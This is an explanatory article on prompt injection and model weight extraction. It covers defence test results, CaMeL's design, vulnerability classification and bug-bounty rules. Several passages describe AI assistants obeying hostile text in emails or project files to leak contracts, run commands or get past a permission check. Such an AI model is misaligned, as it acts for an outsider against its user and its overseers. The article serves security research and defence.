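Spotlighting marks which parts of the input to trust, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two defenses as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. Other defenses use hidden checks, which rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time without the user's request. If the model makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the retrieved text.

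These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them in different ways. The automated attacker also had an advantage against the filters, because it could see their confidence scores, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant could not. The human competitors had only limited information and feedback, but they still succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, compared with 69% for the automated search. Nasr and colleagues concluded that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, but that stacking several does not solve the problem.

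### What newer models can resist

Models have improved a good deal since then. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July 2026, gives results for a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. The probability that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

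These attacks were fixed, so the card also reports tests with attackers who adapt. In one test, a Gray Swan tool that had learned from attacking earlier models made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's filters for incoming text reduced these figures to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios.

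The browser results were better still. Professional testers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on, compared with 31.5% for the previous Opus model. With one filter on incoming text and another on outgoing actions, none succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* interpreted this result optimistically, but noted that OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is strong evidence of improvement, but the true rate may not be zero. If attackers could break 2.3% of similar scenarios, a sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in 20.

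A more recent test is less reassuring. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Google DeepMind, tested seven models against a group of cooperating AI agents. The agents had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. They succeeded if they got the model to make a specific, unrelated tool call, such as recording a blood-pressure reading while it was booking a tutoring session. The calls were mostly harmless because the researchers wanted to measure whether a model follows a stranger's instructions, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous act.

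Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the test, held out in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in ten, and the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in one each. Over the first 150 attempts, Argon resisted virtually every attack from weaker models, but only 87% when the attackers also ran on Argon. A model's score may therefore fall as better attackers become available, even if the model itself doesn't change.

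Google's researchers switched off the Gemini models' external filters for this test, so products with those filters should do better. They did not test Claude or GPT models, and their results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. Developers' own reports are also hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, for example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on the model's connections to other services.

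### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported a success rate of 1% in an earlier test of Anthropic's browser agent, and described it as a meaningful risk. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

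*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63%, and 300 give 95%. At *p* = 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts for a 63% chance, but emails cost almost nothing to send. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security for this reason.

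But real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The table compares its predictions with measured results. The results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's card, those for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat.

| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
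|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |

In all four cases the attackers broke fewer scenarios than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others withstand nearly every attempt. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that every attempt works in one scenario out of 100 and no attempt works in the other 99. An attacker facing one of these scenarios at random would have a 1% chance of success, even after 100 attempts.

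Learning speeds up an attack, because an attacker who studies each failure makes better attempts later. In the Google DeepMind test, the attackers broke 13 of Argon's 100 scenarios within the first 150 attempts and another 21 in the remaining 170. They sped up even though the easiest scenarios had presumably fallen first, which would probably have slowed attackers who weren't learning.

Outside a test, the attacker often can't see why an attempt failed, and repeated failures may alert the defender. The NCSC post recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining the method. Sending the same email to 1,000 firms also doesn't give the attacker 1,000 independent attempts, because if the firms use the same assistant with similar settings, the email may work at most of them or at almost none.

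### Designing the application so that hostile text cannot act

The third kind of defence limits what can happen if the model is fooled. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The NCSC post cites a simpler version, in which a model reading someone's text has only that person's privileges. An email assistant reading a stranger's message could not search the employee's mailbox, because the stranger couldn't either.

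CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is the best-known attempt to build this into a general assistant. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 idea of using one model to plan and another to read. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

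1. **The planning model writes a program.** It sees the employee's request but not the email. Its program, in a restricted form of the Python language, has three steps: fetch the last email, get Bob's address from it, and send the reminder to that address.
2. **An interpreter starts the program.** The interpreter is ordinary software, with no language model in it. It fetches the email and attaches a tag, called a capability, that records where the text came from and who may read it.
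3. **The reading model extracts the address.** This second model sees the email but has no tools. It must return something in the form of an email address.
4. **The interpreter carries the tag over.** The address came from the email, so the interpreter treats it as equally untrusted.
5. **The interpreter checks the rules before it sends anything.** If the firm's policy already lists the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the employee for approval.

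A hostile paragraph in the email could still fool the reading model. But the program has no step that searches for contracts, and the reading model can't add one, so the attacker can at most change the address. Willison's original design would then have sent the reminder to the wrong person. CaMeL added the tags and rules to prevent this.

This works rather like a parameterised query. The planning model fixes the operations before anyone's email arrives, and the email can only supply a value. The guarantee is much stronger than training or filtering gives because it holds however persuasive the hostile text is, though it still depends on correct software and sensible rules. CaMeL also can't ensure that the value is true, so a summary of a dishonest email may still mislead the employee.

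#### What CaMeL costs

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested CaMeL on seven kinds of agent. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, but its utility score, which measures how much legitimate work gets done, was only 31.0%. Nearly all of that work came from four agents in AgentDojo, a widely used test that covers banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. On the other three, which handled GitHub, shopping and daily life, CaMeL completed nothing, because the planning model couldn't lay out the whole task in advance. The paper proposes a rival defence, so its choice of tasks may put CaMeL at a disadvantage, but the failures result from CaMeL's design, which requires that plan.

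Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. If the rules are too strict, the employee will face constant requests for approval and may start clicking "yes" without reading them. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged this burden and wrote that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection.

CaMeL's guarantee has been tested less than the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study that did not test CaMeL. Five of CaMeL's ten authors also worked on that study. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's protection and proposes a formally verified interpreter, but finds that some tasks require looser rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to test CaMeL and similar systems against attackers who know the rules. As of June, it left open whether such systems would withstand a strong adaptive attack or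 fail as the earlier defences had.

### Can design contain the problem?

The case for containment is strongest for agents with narrow jobs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that developers can build useful agents that resist attack by restricting what the agents can do. It considers reliable guarantees unlikely for general-purpose agents that use the current class of language models.

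Meta tried to turn this into everyday guidance with its "Agents Rule of Two". According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the rule says that an agent working without human approval may have at most two of the three properties in Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, called such rules helpful but incomplete. He said researchers had already shown attacks that needed only two of the properties, and he wanted firms to add live monitoring, quick ways to stop an agent and short-lived credentials.

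Others doubt that customers will accept enough restrictions. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* argues that the danger comes from what makes agents useful, because people want them to read their data, understand outside information and act on it. In August 2026 it found no mainstream agent product that used CaMeL. It also said the best-known attacks were still research demonstrations, although a Google study had found 32% more malicious attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025.

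Both views can be right about different parts of the same assistant. If the employee wants a summary of her suppliers' messages, a CaMeL-style system can plan the job in advance and give no tools to the model that reads them. If she also wants it to deal with anything urgent, one supplier may need a corrected order and another a copy of an old invoice, and the system can't plan these steps before the emails are read. The firm could have the assistant draft the replies for her to approve, but she would then have to check each one's recipient, attachments and facts, which is much of the work she wanted the assistant to do.

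## What makes a vulnerability specific to AI

Security teams sort reported flaws by type to help decide who should investigate, how urgent a repair is and whether to pay the finder. Prompt injection and weight extraction don't fit the older types well. Microsoft and Google have each published a rule for separating AI-specific flaws from ordinary software flaws in AI products.

### Two working tests

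For Microsoft, whether an information leak is specific to AI depends on how the attacker obtains the information. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* announced new AI categories for the company's bug bar in 2023. One of them, inferential information disclosure, covers information an attacker can work out by using the model, such as its weights, its training data or other users' inputs. If the attacker instead copies the weights from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft files the flaw under its existing information disclosure category. Microsoft's current table keeps this distinction. It also requires that the attacker can infer the information with sufficient confidence or accuracy, so a vague guess about a model's design would not count.

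Google used a broader test when it launched a bounty for AI products in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google counts an issue as AI-related if interacting with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of it.

The two tests give similar results for four cases:

| Case | Microsoft's categories | Google's definition |
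|---|---|---|
| A misconfigured bucket exposes a model's weights | Ordinary information disclosure | Not AI-related, because nobody has to interact with the model |
| The projection-layer attack of 2024 | Inferential information disclosure | AI-related, because the attack consists of queries to the model |
| A hostile email makes an assistant send out contracts | Inference manipulation, another AI category | AI-related, because the model has to act on the email |
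| A chat page runs code that an attacker has put in a message | An ordinary web flaw | Not AI-related, unless the model has to write the code |

A flaw specific to AI is not necessarily more serious than a conventional one. A storage flaw such as CVE-2026-2473 can give an attacker a complete model, while the projection-layer attack recovers one layer, up to an unknown linear transformation. Google calls the storage flaw "model theft", which describes what the victim loses, but both tests depend on how the attacker gets the model.

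The hostile email does not fit Microsoft's disclosure category well, because the assistant sends the contracts to the attacker, who doesn't need to infer them from the model's behaviour. Microsoft therefore has a separate category, inference manipulation, for attacks that change a model's response to particular requests without changing the model. Google's definition covers both kinds of attack. So does OWASP's *Input threats*, which groups prompt injection with model exfiltration under the heading "threats through use".

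Code injection in a chat page may or may not be specific to AI. Suppose colleagues can share chats, and the page displays each chat's title without making any code in it harmless. An attacker can put a script in a title, and it will run in the browser of anyone who opens the chat. This vulnerability is not specific to AI, because the attack doesn't involve the model and an ordinary web forum could have the same flaw.

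If the page cleans up what users type but not what the model writes, an attacker can send an email that gets the model to include the script in its summary. This attack depends on the model, so it arguably meets Google's definition, but the fix is still the ordinary one of cleaning all text before displaying it. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains several security catalogues, puts failure to check a generative model's output under both AI-specific and general weaknesses in its April 2026 list, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*.

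Both tests also leave out some flaws that mainly affect people who work with AI. A model file that runs hidden code when loaded is an ordinary flaw under either test, because the victim never has to query the model. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts public vulnerability records into three groups: non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI. The supply-chain group would presumably include such files.

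### The case for calling prompt injection a vulnerability

The argument can start from the CERT Coordination Center's definition of a vulnerability. For the email assistant, it goes like this:

1. A vulnerability is any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.
2. The firm's policy is that outsiders may not read its contracts or send mail in an employee's name.
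3. The assistant can search the mailbox and send messages, and it sometimes follows instructions in an outsider's email.
4. An outsider can therefore use the assistant to violate the policy.
5. So the assistant has a vulnerability.

This argument applies to an assistant with particular tools and permissions, and does not show that every successful injection reveals a vulnerability. Microsoft similarly said in 2023 that the ability to inject part of a prompt was not in itself a vulnerability. It did not count adding irrelevant information, but it did count adding an instruction that made the model perform a completely different task, unless only the attacker saw the altered reply.

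MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue entry for prompt injection, describes the consequences as "entirely contextual". The same weakness might make one product output a slur but let an attacker run code through another.

#### "It is inherent to the technology"

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI abuse reports before October 2025, provide a basis for this objection. They distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent to a product feature. In Google's view, a company should often keep such a feature enabled and protect it against large-scale misuse. People want an email assistant because it acts on the content of emails. On this view, an attacker who sends it a hostile email is abusing a feature that works as intended.

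A vulnerability can be inherent in a design, and the CERT definition explicitly allows for design decisions as a cause. MITRE similarly characterises weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or the data that shaped a model. In prompt injection, the part inherent to language models is quite small. Any text a model reads can influence its output, but letting an assistant search a mailbox and write to strangers is a design choice.

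The objection is stronger when the model alone is called vulnerable, because a model with no tools, private data or other users can follow instructions in any text it reads without violating anyone's security policy.

#### "It has no patch"

Security teams expect a vulnerability report to lead to a fix, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. If customers have no fix to install, it may seem more honest to call prompt injection a permanent risk they have to manage.

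A general weakness is different from a flaw in a particular product. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, while the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system assigns identifiers to individual, publicly disclosed flaws. The weakness behind prompt injection may have no general cure, but many of the flaws it causes can be repaired.

For example, GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private issue from GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. The flaw affected versions from 16.0 onwards, and GitLab fixed it in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2.

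In a simpler example from MITRE, an application asks the user for the identifiers of two weaknesses, inserts them into a prompt and has a chatbot explain the difference. An attacker enters the second identifier followed by an instruction to write a pirate-style poem about parrots. The developer can stop this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by a number. This works because the application, unlike an email assistant, doesn't need free text from the user.

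The objection still partly holds when the only remedy is a more resistant model. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 5% to 0.5%, it is unclear whether the developer has fixed the flaw, and the flaw might return in a later model. MITRE recommends repeating the tests whenever a product's model or weights change.

MITRE seems too optimistic about some other remedies. In one example, it claims that telling a model not to reveal a secret significantly reduces the risk, but in tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attackers nearly always beat such defences. MITRE also suggests keeping the secret out of the prompt, which is much safer.

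#### "The fault lies in the application"

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* states this objection in its title. According to CVE Board minutes, a CVE Program working group on AI similarly emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The email assistant partly supports this view, because the same model could do far less harm in an application without a tool for sending email.

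However, this objection presupposes that the vulnerability exists and concerns only who is responsible for it. It also understates the model's contribution. In the Gray Swan benchmark, the same attacks succeeded far more often against some models than against others, so a firm could make its assistant safer by changing only the model. MITRE mainly describes the weakness as a fault in how a product builds its prompts, but it also lists training that fails to account for malicious inputs as a possible cause.

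The dispute matters most when different companies supply the model and the application. Microsoft controlled the application in which researchers found EchoLeak, so it could fix the vulnerability regardless of how much the model had contributed.

### Weight extraction and the paying customer

The argument for treating weight extraction as a vulnerability is about confidentiality:

1. The provider's policy is that customers may have the model's answers but not its weights.
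2. The interface returns numbers from which a customer can calculate some of the weights.
3. A customer can therefore obtain information that the policy withholds.
4. So the interface has a vulnerability.

The first premise fails if the weights are already public.

The three objections to calling prompt injection a vulnerability are weaker when applied to weight extraction. Every answer depends on the weights and may reveal something about them, but the cheapest 2024 attack relied on combining logprobs with logit bias. Providers had chosen to offer that combination and later restricted it as a partial fix. The researchers queried the providers' own interfaces, so no customer's application was at fault.

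The main objection is that the customer is just using the product. They pay the listed price, send requests that the documentation allows and do some algebra on the replies. They don't use anyone else's password or involve any other customer's data. On this view, a company that sells numbers cannot complain when a buyer finds a pattern in them. Finlayson and colleagues even regarded the leak as a useful feature for customers.

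A customer who is entitled to each of a model's answers is not necessarily entitled to everything those answers reveal together. Suppose a company sells access to a device that encrypts any message with a secret key. If a customer could calculate the key from the encrypted messages, engineers would call the device broken, even though every request was allowed. A model's weights are like the key, because the provider never offered to sell them.

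This reply is much weaker for distillation, which leaves the weights secret. The provider mostly objects that the customer broke its terms or trained a competing model, and fixing a leak would solve neither problem. Recovering hidden reasoning is closer to weight extraction, because the provider deliberately withheld that text.

Microsoft's current table gives a strict example of model theft, in which an attacker makes a functionally equivalent copy using only the model's responses. A distilled model that usually matches the original's responses would not meet that standard. The table also covers inferring a model's architecture or weights, which better describes the projection-layer attack.

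### Security in one company, safety in another

Microsoft treats prompt injection as a security vulnerability when it has a security impact. It rates an injection Critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating falls to Important. Microsoft lists harmful content separately, without severity ratings.

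OpenAI classes similar attacks differently. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security programme. The new programme covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive data or perform a harmful action. It accepts issues that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It also covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and flaws that expose other proprietary information.

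This does not mean OpenAI denies that prompt injection can be a security vulnerability. Its safety and security teams both sort the reports and may move them from one programme to the other. OpenAI sends flaws that let users exceed their authorised permissions to the security programme, which may help explain the division. When a hostile email makes an employee's assistant forward a contract she is allowed to read, no permission check fails, because the assistant is using her access. For the firm, though, an outsider has obtained a document they were not allowed to see.

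That outcome seems a better basis for classification than whether a permission check failed. If a burglar persuades a caretaker to open a flat, the lock has worked properly, but the tenant has still suffered a security breach. Microsoft's ratings reflect this better than OpenAI's division does. But OpenAI's division has the practical advantage that a researcher can report a harmful agent without first proving that it has a conventional security flaw.

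Google has partly avoided the question. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced that the company's AI bounty would combine the reward tables for abuse and security. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one panel reviews the reports and pays the highest reward available in either category.

Google's programme covers some prompt injections, although the same article says they are outside it. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two qualifying examples. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. The exclusion appears to apply to injections that only affect content. Google prefers to receive those through its products' feedback tools, which record details that its safety teams need, such as the model version.

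### How public catalogues class the two attacks

Security specialists also use several catalogues that don't belong to any one provider. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks for people who build products on language models. MITRE's ATLAS lists techniques attackers use against AI systems. NIST AI 100-2, from the US standards institute, defines and groups attacks on machine learning. CWE and CVE cover all kinds of software.

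| Catalogue | Prompt injection | Weight extraction |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | First on the 2026 list | No separate category; part of "Unbounded Consumption" in the 2025 edition |
| MITRE ATLAS | Technique AML.T0051, "LLM Prompt Injection" | Technique AML.T0024.002, "Extract AI Model" |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | NISTAML.018, "Prompt Injection" | A privacy attack |
| CWE 4.20 (April 2026) | CWE-1427, a type of command injection | No entry in its AI list |
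| CVE | Individual flaws in named products | A 2019 record covers the copying of an email filter |

*Prompt Injection*, an online table of cross-references, matches the attack to its ATLAS and NIST identifiers. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* gives the ATLAS number for model extraction and lists it next to techniques for learning about training data. ATLAS and NIST therefore group weight extraction with other attempts to infer secrets from a model's behaviour, much as Microsoft does.

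#### OWASP's list

OWASP treats model extraction as a problem of excessive use. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 edition dropped model theft as a separate category. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* groups extraction with attacks that overload a service or run up its bill, because all of them depend on unrestricted queries. This grouping makes sense for distillation, which usually needs many answers from the model.

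It fits the projection-layer attack less well. Limits on queries would slow that attack, but the underlying problem is what the replies reveal. OWASP cites the attack and recommends restricting logprobs and logit bias, which reduces what each reply reveals rather than how many replies a customer can get.

The 2026 edition kept the same ten categories but reordered eight of them, so model theft still has no category of its own. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists "excessive agency" third, after prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. Excessive agency covers the risks of giving an AI system too much power to act. An attack on the email assistant could therefore involve both prompt injection, through the hostile text, and excessive agency, through the assistant's permissions. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, said in an OWASP (2026) announcement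 that security must assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and put enforceable controls on what it can access and do.

Prompt injection's first place in the ranking reflects expert judgement more than a count of known incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that practitioners put it first even though relatively few incidents had been recorded. The records could understate the problem, because victims may miss many of these attacks.

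OWASP also defines prompt injection broadly. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and includes cases where users trigger unexpected behaviour by accident. An older version, *LLM01*, used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. Two organisations that report how many "prompt injections" they have seen may therefore be counting quite different events.

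#### Weaknesses and individual flaws

MITRE's April 2026 list of AI-related weaknesses has 17 entries, four of which it classes as specific to AI. CWE-1427 is one of those four, but MITRE also lists it among general weaknesses that often appear in products without AI. This is puzzling because the entry concerns prompts for language models. MITRE acknowledges that it is still hard to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. This may be one reason the list has no entry for weight extraction, which is an attack. The matching weakness might be an interface that reveals too much numerical detail. MITRE released version 5.0 of CWE in October 2026 (*News & Events*, 2026).

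The hostile email may not belong under CWE-1427. MITRE advises that indirect injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause, such as trusting a third-party source that the product should not have. For example, in Eclipse Theia, a framework for building programming tools, an attacker could put files in a code project that replaced the AI assistant's system instructions when someone opened the project. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists this flaw under both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, an older entry for including functionality from an untrusted source.

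The number of records under CWE-1427 is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is, because other injection flaws may appear only under older entries, and some never get a public record. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, showed 29 records in November 2026.

CVE records can also cover attacks that copy a model. OWASP cites CVE-2019-20634, which concerns an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. The filter put its scores in email headers, and researchers used those scores to train a copy and learn which messages would get through. This was distillation rather than weight extraction, but the harm went beyond commercial competition because the copy helped attackers get past a security control.

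An issue can have a CVE record even if not everyone would call it a vulnerability. In 2023 Microsoft listed system prompt extraction among its new vulnerability types, but it does not count this as a vulnerability in its current table. OWASP still has a category for such leaks, which it renamed "hidden context exposure" in 2026. On November 11, 2026, a security company published CVE-2026-126767 for OpsTree REMS because logged-in users could make the product's chat assistant reveal its system prompt.

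## Which prompt injection reports qualify for a bounty

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all have public rules that let researchers earn a bounty by showing that an attacker's text makes someone else's assistant leak data or do something harmful. None of the three pays researchers just for making a chatbot misbehave in their own conversations.

### The programmes and their dates

Microsoft launched its bounty for AI products on October 12, 2023. Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI bug reports on October 26, as an extension of an existing bounty.

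Microsoft's programme, now called the Copilot Bounty Program, covers the consumer version of Copilot, which researchers must test with a personal account. It does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product that had the EchoLeak flaw. Microsoft ran a bounty for that product from February 17 to March 18, 2026, but only for participants in a hacking event called Zero Day Quest. A similar flaw found today would qualify only if another Microsoft programme covered it or if the company applied its Standard Award Policy, which can cover reports outside its individual programmes.

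Google moved AI reports into a separate programme on October 6, 2025. The programme covers the AI features of products such as Search, Gmail and the Gemini app, and pays less for flaws in less prominent products. OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026. It runs alongside an older security bounty, whose rewards OpenAI raised this November, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

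Anthropic also has a public bounty, but its policy of May 7, 2026 does not mention prompt injection. The policy limits the programme to "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code" and excludes problems with "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks and false answers. If a hostile email made Claude send out a user's files, Anthropic could regard this as a flaw in the product's code, which the bounty covers, or as a bad response from the model, which it excludes.

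One passage suggests some injections would qualify. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, normally asks permission before running a command. Anthropic still accepts reports of ways around that check, though it warns that it will probably close many as duplicates because it is already working on a broader fix. An injection that got a command past the check would therefore seem, at least in principle, to be a code flaw.

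AWS has published no rule for paying researchers who find prompt injection in its Bedrock service. When AWS opened a vulnerability disclosure programme in September 2024, The Stack reported that the security researcher Nick Frichette had stressed it was not a bug bounty. The July 2025 version of the AWS policy mentions store credit and merchandise as rewards but has no rule specific to prompt injection. In September 2026, AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* page still directed reports about cloud services to this programme.

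Amazon has a paid programme for Nova, its own family of models. It covers prompt injection and jailbreaks, according to CyberScoop, but only researchers and academic teams that Amazon selects can take part.

### Harm to someone other than the attacker

Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes prompt injections without "a security impact on users other than the attacker". Google's 2023 criteria cover injections that affect a victim's account or assets, or decisions about a victim. OpenAI requires the attacker's text to "reliably hijack a victim's agent". For ordinary flaws, AWS similarly excludes self-exploitation "unless it can be used to attack a different account".

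A person who tricks an assistant into searching their own mailbox normally gets only what they could have opened anyway. To show harm to someone else, a researcher could set up two test accounts, send the hostile message from account A to account B, ask the assistant in B for a summary, and show that a dummy contract from B had arrived in A. A screenshot of the assistant obeying a strange instruction would show only that the model could be influenced.

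This condition works less well when the victim is a business rather than another user. Suppose a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to approve a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The shop loses money, but no other user's data or account is involved, so a report of it may not qualify under Microsoft's wording. OpenAI has a separate category for one version of this problem, where one of its agents performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website "at scale".

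### A security impact

Microsoft's bug bar gives prompt injection a severity level only if the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user. If the attacker can only "influence or manipulate the generated output", Microsoft gives no severity level and labels the result a "Content-related issue". The Copilot bounty requires at least Moderate severity and separately excludes content-related issues, so manipulated output alone does not qualify.

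When Microsoft introduced the AI categories in August 2023, it said it would assign higher severity if a manipulated response was shown directly to other users or used to make decisions that affected them. The current table no longer lists either case for prompt injection.

The change could matter for fraud. For example, hidden text in a supplier's email could make an assistant give the wrong bank details in its summary, leading an employee to pay a criminal. The assistant would have written a false sentence without leaking anything or using any privileges. This would have been a good candidate for a high rating under the 2023 explanation, because the attacker's text changed what another user saw. It looks like a content issue under the current table, although Microsoft calls the table a guideline and can depart from it.

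Google's 2023 criteria fit this case better because they include injections into tools whose response is "used to make decisions that directly affect victim users". OpenAI's main category requires a leak or a harmful action by the agent, and a false summary may be neither. But OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Removing hidden text from emails before the model reads them might be such a step.

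A researcher can sometimes meet this condition by extending the attack slightly. For example, an injected instruction that makes an assistant write a false summary might also make it put a line from another test email into a web address. The same weakness would then cause a data leak as well as a content issue.

### How much the victim has to do

Microsoft rates a zero-click injection of this kind Critical and one that needs "one or more clicks" Important. Both severity levels qualify for the Copilot bounty. Red Hat, which sells business software, makes the same distinction in its ratings for AI flaws.

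The official record for EchoLeak lists no user interaction, although the victim had to ask Copilot a question. Microsoft therefore seems to count only the extra steps an attack needs as user interaction, such as clicking a link in the answer, and not ordinary use of the assistant.

Microsoft also normally refuses to pay for flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". An attack that needs one click on a link that looks like part of a normal summary should be well within this limit, but one that needs the employee to copy a long command from an email, open a terminal and run it probably would not be.

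Google's criteria focus on what the victim knows and agrees to. Its 2023 criteria cover injections that are "invisible to victims" and change the victim's account or assets. The 2025 programme covers leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* summarises the rules as also covering lasting manipulation of someone's AI environment "without significant user interaction". Such manipulation might include planting false instructions in an assistant's memory.

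A user can click a link or button without approving what it does. An employee who clicks "view invoice" has not agreed to send her contracts to a stranger, even if the link sends them. If the assistant shows her the recipient and the attachments and she presses "send", Google could more reasonably conclude that she approved the transfer. Cases between these two are harder to judge, such as when the confirmation box shows the recipient but not the full message.

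Several injection flaws in Amazon's programming assistants show how a company can repair this kind of problem by adding a step for the user. In AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin dated October 7, the company described attacks reported by outside researchers:

- In Amazon Q Developer, a user with an open chat had to access a malicious file deliberately. The assistant could then run commands such as "find" and "grep" without asking. AWS made it ask first from July 17, 2025.
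- Another attack on the same product required the developer to accept a suggestion that included a command such as "ping". The command could send data out inside a request to look up a web address. AWS added a confirmation step on July 29.
- In Kiro, another coding tool, an attacker with access to the local system could plant instructions that led to code execution. AWS added a confirmation step on August 1, but only for Kiro's "Supervised" mode.

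AWS thanked the researchers and did not mention payment. Under Microsoft's severity scale, these flaws might have dropped from Critical to Important because a user had to open a file or accept a suggestion, but that requirement alone would not have made them ineligible for a bounty.

A report may also not qualify if the attack depends on a setting the user chose. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible for this and does not treat it as a vulnerability.

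### How often the attack has to work

Of these companies, only OpenAI publishes a minimum success rate. An attack on a victim's agent must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". Microsoft requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest version of the product, and Anthropic asks for steps detailed enough to repeat the attack.

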